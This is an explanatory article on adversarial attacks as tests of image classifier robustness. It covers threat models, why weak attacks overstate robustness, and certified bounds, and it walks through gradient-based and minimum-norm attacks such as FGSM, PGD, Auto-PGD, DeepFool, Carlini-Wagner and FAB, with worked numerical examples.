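# Adversarial attacks as tests of image classifiers: the main attack families and how weak attacks overstate robustness

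## What adversarial testing measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the picture that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers use these attacks to measure robustness, meaning how reliably the classifier still classifies pictures correctly when somebody tampers with them.

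Some researchers run adversarial tests to protect a system that people have a motive to fool, such as a spam filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two more reasons: finding out how a system behaves in the worst case, and tracking how far machine vision still falls short of human vision. Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody is attacking, because random testing seldom finds rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

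When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been poor, and the test result looks the same either way. According to *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the usual result is that evaluations contain errors that make classifiers look more robust than they are.

### From pixels to a label

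An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, which software usually scales to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, is a function with adjustable weights that turns this list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

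The loss is a single number that measures how bad the classifier's output is, given the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss. In training, an engineer holds the images fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, using the derivatives with respect to them to make the loss rise.

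The margin, a quantity used often in this field, is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. An attacker has to push it below zero to make the classifier choose the wrong class. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", its margin is 0.3.

An adversarial example is an image changed within a stated limit so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true label stays the same. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In one of their comparisons, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under heavy random noise, but none after far smaller changes chosen by an optimiser. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, working in computer security, found the same weakness independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published at a conference in 2013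 and posted online in 2017, they used gradients to alter a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as a 7. They also got malicious PDF files past learned malware detectors. Against the simplest detector, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, such a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion of at most ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

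An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The targeted attack is at least as hard, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

The attacker chooses a perturbation δ and adds it to the image x to get x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, as measured by a norm. Four norms are in common use. The last column of the table gives the size, under each norm, of the same perturbation of a three-pixel grey image, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1).

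| Norm | What it measures | Size of the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | about 0.17 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 |
| ℓ0 | number of values that change | 3 |

The most common budget for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. The 0.031 in the model claim is the same number in decimals. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still treat it as the standard budget. Much smaller changes often fool ordinary networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a well-known network's label for a photograph by shifting each value by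 about one step.

A budget only makes sense if changes of that size don't change the true label. Norms are a crude way to ensure this, and they describe real attackers badly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign isn't trying to keep the ℓ∞ norm of the change small. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend norms because a precise limit makes claims testable, and because a classifier that fails under tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. However, a good score under one norm is no evidence that a classifier is safe against realistic attacks.

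The last element is what the attacker knows, which separates the main families of attack. A white-box attacker has the weights and the code, and can compute gradients to run gradient-based attacks. A black-box attacker lacks these, but can run a score-based attack if each query returns the class scores, or a decision-based attack if it returns only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a stand-in model and then tries them on the target. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) sorts attacks in much the same way.

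Researchers normally test in the white-box setting, even when the real system would keep its weights private. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume the attacker knows the whole mechanism and rely only on a small, replaceable secret such as a key. White-box testing also saves work, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so true robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks.

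### The usual test images, and adversarial training

Most adversarial tests use one of three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and cats. The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The labels of ImageNet's test images are not public, so researchers report results on the validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

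The best-known way to make a classifier more robust is adversarial training. At each training step, the engineer runs an attack on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of [ the maximum over allowed δ of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

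The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers train against whatever the attack finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training therefore comes with no guarantee, and that someone has to measure afterwards how much robustness it produced. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unchanged images (clean accuracy). One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, finds that recent models have narrowed this gap but it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

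### Why a measured score is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum over δ, an image counts as 0 if any δ within the budget makes the classifier wrong. The zero perturbation is always allowed, so an image the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as 0. When ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy.

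Trying every δ is out of the question. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings (from 8 steps down to 8 steps up), which makes roughly 10^3,780 allowed versions of one picture. So the evaluator runs an attack, counts the images that survive it, and reports that share. How the reported share relates to the true one follows in four steps:

1. An image is robust only if no allowed perturbation fools the classifier. One that does fool it therefore proves the image vulnerable, and anyone can check the proof by measuring δ and running the classifier once.
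2. An attack tries a tiny part of the allowed perturbations. If all of those fail, one of the untried ones may still work.
3. The images that an attack breaks are therefore some of the vulnerable images, and perhaps not all of them.
4. So the share that survives is at least as large as true robust accuracy. It is an upper limit.

The first step assumes that the attack respects the threat model. If the code accidentally exceeds the perturbation budget, the resulting successes prove nothing. The argument needs no other assumption, and it holds for every attack, good or bad.

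The argument doesn't show how far the upper limit is above the true value. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the problem in statistical terms. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, but the error that an evaluator measures with a particular attack is biased downward, which overstates robustness. Using more test images doesn't reduce this bias. With 10,000 images, the sampling error in an accuracy figure is about half a percentage point, while the error from a weak attack can be tens of points.

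The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show the size of the effect. The network and the budget of 8/255 stay the same throughout:

| What the evaluator ran | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| no attack | 87.3% |
| transfer from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| transfer from a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| white-box attack, one gradient step | 56.1% |
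| white-box attack, 7 gradient steps | 50.0% |
| white-box attack, 20 gradient steps | 45.8% |

Every figure below the first row is a correct upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, which is unknown. An evaluator who had run only the first transfer attack could have truthfully reported that it lowered the network's accuracy by barely a percentage point. The lowest figure is the most informative. It shows that true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, but the table doesn't show how much lower it might be.

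Sometimes simple arithmetic exposes an inflated score. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on pixel values between 0 and 1, after testing with a one-step attack. Anyone who may move each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey square one label, whatever the picture used to be, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. (The budget is also absurd, since a grey square no longer has a true label.)

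Even in early tests, failed searches made classifiers look more robust than they were. When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors in 2013, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other type of classifier they tested. This was because the networks' output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so a search that followed the slope stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that made each malicious file more like legitimate ones, many more attacks on the same networks succeeded.

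### Lower limits from proofs

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the condition in terms of margins. If the true class scores higher than every other class over the whole allowed set, that set contains no adversarial example.

Checking that condition exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computing time can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Most methods therefore work with a larger, simpler set that is sure to contain every output the network can produce. If all margins are positive on the larger set, they are positive on the real one, and the proof is complete. If some margin is negative, it may be negative only for outputs that the simplification added, so the result is inconclusive.

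Another route is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L. Brau and colleagues explain that dividing the gap between the top two logits by √2·L then gives an ℓ2 distance within which the prediction cannot change. This takes a single run of the network. They also warn that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong network can get a certificate for its wrong answer, so certified accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified.

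Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because it counts only images proven robust and some of the others may be robust too. Attacks give an upper limit, because an image that survives them may still be vulnerable. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports both limits for a network tested on MNIST. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust. A fast proof method certified 14% of them, a slower one 22%, and the two in sequence 36%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 36% and 48%, and changing only the proof method more than doubled the lower limit.

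Proofs have not replaced attacks, mainly because they are hard to get for the networks people most want to test. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best uncertified defences often had orders of magnitude more estimated robustness than anyone could certify. Brau and colleagues describe that gap as narrowing. Jung and Szyller observe that certificates and reported robust accuracy are also open to different challenges. One counterexample inside the certified distance refutes a certificate, but a robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failure on 40% of images, so a critic has to show that the accuracy is lower. The average also doesn't show which images are easiest to attack, or how small a change makes the classifier get them wrong.

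### A worked example with three pixels

For a linear classifier one can compute the truth exactly and compare it with what a weak test would report. Suppose an image has three pixels and the classifier has two classes. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and for this image it comes to 0.30. Each pixel may move by at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞), and none is so close to black or white that it runs out of room. A perturbation δ then changes the margin by

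2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃

The worst perturbation, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) from the table of norms, moves each pixel as far as possible against the sign of its weight. It changes the margin by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.35, which leaves −0.05. The classifier gets the image wrong, so the image is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the largest possible drop in the margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3.5.

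Now take an evaluator who doesn't work this out and tries random perturbations instead, drawing each δ evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. A try succeeds only if it lowers the margin by more than 0.30, so it has to come within 0.05 of the worst possible drop. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for how far each pixel's change is from its worst value. Success then requires

2a₁ + a₂ + 0.5a₃ < 0.05

The allowed perturbations form a cube with sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.008. The successful ones fill a small pyramid in one corner, with edges of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Its volume is a sixth of their product, about 0.0000208, or exactly 1/384 of the cube's volume.

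The chance that 20 tries all fail is (383/384)²⁰, or about 95%. On a test set of a thousand images like this one, the evaluator would report a robust accuracy of around 95%, although the true figure would be zero. The evaluator would need about 1,150 tries per image to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

With a smaller budget of 0.08, the largest possible drop is 0.28. The margin stays positive at 0.02, so the image is robust, and it is certified for any budget below about 0.086 (0.30 divided by 3.5). Twenty random tries will fail here as well, so the evaluator's notes would most likely be identical to those for the vulnerable case.

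Random search does far worse on real images because they have many more pixels. Suppose an image has n pixel values, all with weights of the same size. The worst perturbation lowers the margin in proportion to n, because every change pushes the same way. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. The worst perturbation's effect is √(3n) times the typical random effect, which is 3 times for three values and 96 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the worst perturbation on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. Because the model was linear, 99% was the exact worst-case error rate at that ε.

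An attacker with white-box access would have needed one try on the three-pixel image. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so the signs of the gradient give the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, and following it does not guarantee finding the worst perturbation.

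## Gradient-based attacks

A gradient-based attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, then changes the pixel values to increase the loss. A forward pass through the network computes the logits and the loss, and a backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, one backward pass gives all 3,072 derivatives, using a small multiple of the computation needed to classify the image.

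In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the input where the attacker computed it. A perturbation of 8/255 may extend well beyond that region, so nearly all later attacks recompute the gradient repeatedly.

### Two problems to solve

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two problems that an attacker can set out to solve:

- Fixed budget: among all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, find the one that maximises Loss(x + δ, y).
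- Minimum norm: among all δ that make the classifier wrong, find the one with the smallest ‖δ‖.

In both cases x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each image at one value of ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found for each image. The estimated robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images for which this size is larger than ε. If the sizes for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, a single run gives estimates of 100% at ε = 0.005, 50% at ε = 0.03 and zero at ε = 0.06. These estimates are upper limits because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

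A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget is more informative than accuracy at a single budget. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models and found that which of two defences is more robust to the same attack can change with the budget or the number of steps. To draw such a curve with a fixed-budget attack, they searched for the smallest successful ε for each image.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

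Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It treats the loss as if it were linear over the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction, clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. The size of each derivative doesn't matter because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately, and if the loss is linear, no smaller change would increase it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

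FGSM was fast enough to use during training. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, it fooled one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks on 89.4% of images. After they trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, the figure fell to 17.9%. This result covers only one perturbation per image, and a network can misclassify many points that a single long step skips, so the drop may overstate the gain in robustness.

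An image with one adjustable pixel shows how this happens. Suppose the pixel may move by d, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is

0.02 − d + 10d²

At d = 0 the margin is 0.02, so the classifier is right. The slope there is −1, so increasing d lowers the margin. FGSM takes the full step to d = 0.1. The margin there is 0.02 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.02, the same as at d = 0, and the attack fails.

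An iterative attack can take two steps of 0.025 and recompute the slope in between. The first step reaches d = 0.025, where the margin is 0.00125. The slope there is −0.5, still negative, so the second step continues in the same direction to d = 0.05. The margin there is 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.025 = −0.005, so the classifier is wrong. It is wrong everywhere from about d = 0.028 to d = 0.072, which is 22% of the allowed range, so a single random guess would have had a better chance of success than FGSM.

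Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets FGSM never fooled the network on every image, even with a very large ε. Increasing ε can't make the worst allowed perturbation less harmful, so the failures came from how FGSM searches for a perturbation. FGSM is now obsolete as a test of robustness, but the attacks that replaced it still use its update as their basic step.

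### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues made the first improvement to FGSM by repeating it with smaller steps. Dong and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for both attacking and training classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

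With k counting the steps and α for the step size, the update rule is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(xₖ, y)) )

Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point that the threat model allows. The steps are:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
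4. Project. Under ℓ∞, this means cutting back any value that is more than ε from its original or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

Under ℓ2 the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ whenever it becomes longer than ε.

The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. In the one-pixel example, a step size of 0.1 takes d from 0 to 0.1, where the slope has changed sign, and the next step takes it back to 0. The attack alternates between these two points forever, so a thousand steps are no better than one. A step size of 0.001 doesn't overshoot, but it needs 28 steps to reach the first wrong answer, and an attacker who stops after 20 will report a failure. With a step size of 0.025, two steps are enough.

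The loss may have several peaks within the perturbation budget, and an attack that climbs from one starting point reaches only one of them. Evaluators therefore use random restarts, running the attack from several random points and counting it as successful if any run succeeds. Each restart takes as much computation as the first run.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points for each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They let each run continue until the loss levelled off. The runs found peaks in the loss that were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but the peaks had nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient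 methods seldom find them.

### Which loss to maximise

The conjecture is about the height of the loss, but an image with a high loss can still be classified correctly. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and the others about 0.09 each. Its prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.61. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy may therefore return the correctly classified image instead of the misclassified one.

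Three losses are in common use. Write z for the logits, y for the true class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the logits in descending order:

- cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- margin loss = (highest logit other than z_y) − z_y
- DLR loss = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The margin loss is minus the margin, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and needs at least three classes.

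The reason for dividing is that multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves every predicted label unchanged, and so leaves the true robustness unchanged, but it can change what an attack finds. The picture of a cat with logits of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2 gives these values:

| Loss | Original logits | All logits × 100 | Unaffected by rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 0.57 | about 10⁻¹³ | no |
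| margin loss | −0.3 | −30 | no |
| DLR loss | −0.077 | −0.077 | yes |

Adding the same constant to every logit affects none of the three losses. Rescaling the logits causes the most trouble for cross-entropy. Its gradient weights the true class's logit by one minus that class's probability, and each other logit by its own class's probability. All these weights approach zero as the classifier becomes confident in the true class. A sign step ignores the gradient's length, so small weights do little harm until rounding turns the derivatives into zeros. The margin loss's gradient scales in proportion to the logits, so only an extreme rescaling would disturb it.

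Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The most consistently effective version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss and 50.5% with DLR. The margin loss was less dependable than DLR on individual models, where it did up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

These results also bear on the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein measured nearly the same accuracy on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network under a cross-entropy attack (44.8%) and a targeted DLR attack (44.3%). On another published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 71.4% under the first attack and 37.5% under the second. PGD with cross-entropy seems close to the best gradient-based attack on networks trained against PGD, but this doesn't extend to other defences.

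### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, even when the search is going badly. Croce and Hein observed that its loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with long steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the loss and the number of steps.

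Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in part of the previous move:

u = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ Loss(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (u − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The last term, the momentum, adds a quarter of the previous move to the next one, which damps the back-and-forth motion that long steps cause. The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross a pixel's entire allowed range.

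At a series of checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
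- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far, because short steps are most useful near the best candidate.

On the one-pixel example, Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 0.2. Its first step would take d to 0.2, but projection limits it to 0.1. The slope there points the other way, so an ordinary step would take d to −0.1, but momentum changes this to −0.025. The next update gives d = 0.0375, where the margin is −0.003 and the attack succeeds. Without momentum, d would alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 until the algorithm halved the step size, then between 0.1 and 0 until it halved it again. The next step, of length 0.05, would take d to 0.05.

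Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) and gave every run the same number of steps. They compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six on each model, which favours PGD. Auto-PGD still produced a lower robust accuracy on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were defences with misleading gradients, where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε.

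On average, though, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with DLR, compared with the most consistently effective single version of PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by more than 4 points. This evidence suggests that an evaluator with old PGD code would gain more by changing the loss than by changing the step sizes.

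### Targeted runs

An untargeted attack with the margin or DLR loss always pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The easiest error may be in another direction. An evaluator can look for it by running a targeted attack for each of several wrong classes and counting the image as broken if any run produces an error. The targeted DLR loss for a class t is

−(z_y − z_t) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

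The targeted loss needs a different denominator from the untargeted loss. If the target were the third-highest class, the untargeted denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with five untargeted runs from random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, in one case by more than 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better. The targeted runs had nearly twice as many steps in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting.

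Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, looked for a cheaper way to get most of that gain. Their simplest variant of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR from then on. A second variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table gives robust accuracy and running time on two adversarially trained networks of the same design, at ε = 8/255:

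| Version of Auto-PGD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 70.3% (272 s) | 44.1% (213 s) |
| DLR | 68.2% (276 s) | 39.6% (216 s) |
| cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.7% (276 s) | 39.0% (215 s) |
| the same, with extra early steps | 67.4% (275 s) | 38.9% (215 s) |
| targeted DLR | 67.3% (1,938 s) | 38.8% (1,241 s) |

The second variant came within 0.2 points of the targeted runs in about a sixth of the time. Reversing the order of the losses gave worse results than plain DLR. The comparison included only robust networks, so it is unclear whether the shortcut also works on defences where cross-entropy fails badly.

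### Finding the smallest perturbation

Minimum-norm attacks go back to Szegedy and colleagues, who minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss with a general-purpose optimiser. It worked, but it was slow. DeepFool, from 2015, is much faster because it uses geometry. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and margin m(x), the shortest route to the decision boundary under ℓ2 is a straight line at right angles to it:

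δ = −( m(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the margin, takes this step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary by dividing the difference in logits by the length of that difference's gradient, then steps towards the nearest boundary. The steps tend to end on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finishes by making the whole perturbation 2% longer.

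In the one-pixel example, DeepFool moves d to 0.02, then 0.0267, then 0.0276, which is almost on the boundary. The extra 2% brings it to 0.0282, where the margin is just below zero. The attack needs no step size because the margin and slope determine how far to go.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average perturbation relative to the length of the image, using the ℓ2 norm. On one CIFAR-10 network, it was 2.3% with DeepFool, 2.4% with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 12% with FGSM. DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the older method and 0.18 for FGSM. The ℓ2 norm puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount. DeepFool's weakness is that it stops at the first boundary crossing, which may not be close to the original image.

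Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accepted a much higher cost to get smaller perturbations. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( highest logit other than z_t − z_t, 0 )

The second term falls to zero as soon as the target class has the highest logit, and from then on only the distance matters. (An optional setting makes the attack continue until the target leads by a chosen amount.) The procedure is as follows:

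1. Write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without any clipping.
2. Choose a value for c and run the optimiser Adam, which adapts its step size for each variable.
3. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller c. If it fails, try a larger one. Keep the closest adversarial example.
4. Round the pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding undoes the attack, adjust single values until it works again.

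The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the optimiser reaches the wrong class but changes the image more than necessary.

The choice of loss matters for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss terms on MNIST with random target classes. Three of the losses computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. The logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, with average distances of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of a probability averages about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but is about ½ near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

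With this attack, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their full comparison of losses used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, while an Auto-PGD run often takes 100. Evaluators still use the margin loss, often inside PGD, but other methods now find small perturbations with a fraction of the computation.

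One of the faster methods is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built on the same geometry as DeepFool. It keeps working after it has crossed the boundary:

1. Approximate the nearest decision boundary by a flat surface, using the logits and gradients at the current image.
2. Find the closest point on that surface to the current image, and the closest point to the original image. Both points must be valid images.
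3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, and slightly beyond it. The second point gets more weight when the current image is far from the surface, up to a cap.
4. If the new image fools the classifier, record its distance and go back a tenth of the way towards the original image.
5. Repeat from step 1. At the end, search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original image for a closer crossing.

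DeepFool uses only the first of the two points in step 2. FAB also uses the second, which keeps pulling the search towards the original image, so FAB follows the boundary and finds closer and closer crossings. Random restarts begin at half the best distance found so far. The attack has no step size. Multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change its result, because the constant cancels when FAB divides a difference of logits by its gradient.

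A full run of FAB computes the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers one wrong class at a time. It is regularly used as part of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that also contains Auto-PGD.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A slow attack can look strong simply because it has had more computing time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore count queries, with each forward or backward pass as one query. They ran seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and allowed each run at most 1,000 queries per image. They then built a set of attacks for each norm by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They chose the sets using 17 of the models, and the sets did almost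 as well on the other 13.

The attacks they selected show which minimum-norm methods currently do best. The shares below are of a total of 12,000 queries per image:

| Norm | Attacks with the largest shares | Models on which the set equalled or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (71%) | no comparison |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin (75%) | 20 of 30 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD (51%), ALMA (25%) | 29 of 30 |
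| ℓ∞ | APGDmin (63%), PDPGD (29%) | 13 of 30 |

APGDmin is Scionis and colleagues' adaptation of Auto-PGD. It keeps Auto-PGD's updates but changes the perturbation budget during the run, shrinking it after each success and enlarging it after each failure. This idea comes from the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). FMN makes up a small share of the sets for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA use the weighted sum of distance and loss, but adjust the weight during a single run instead of restarting for each value of c.

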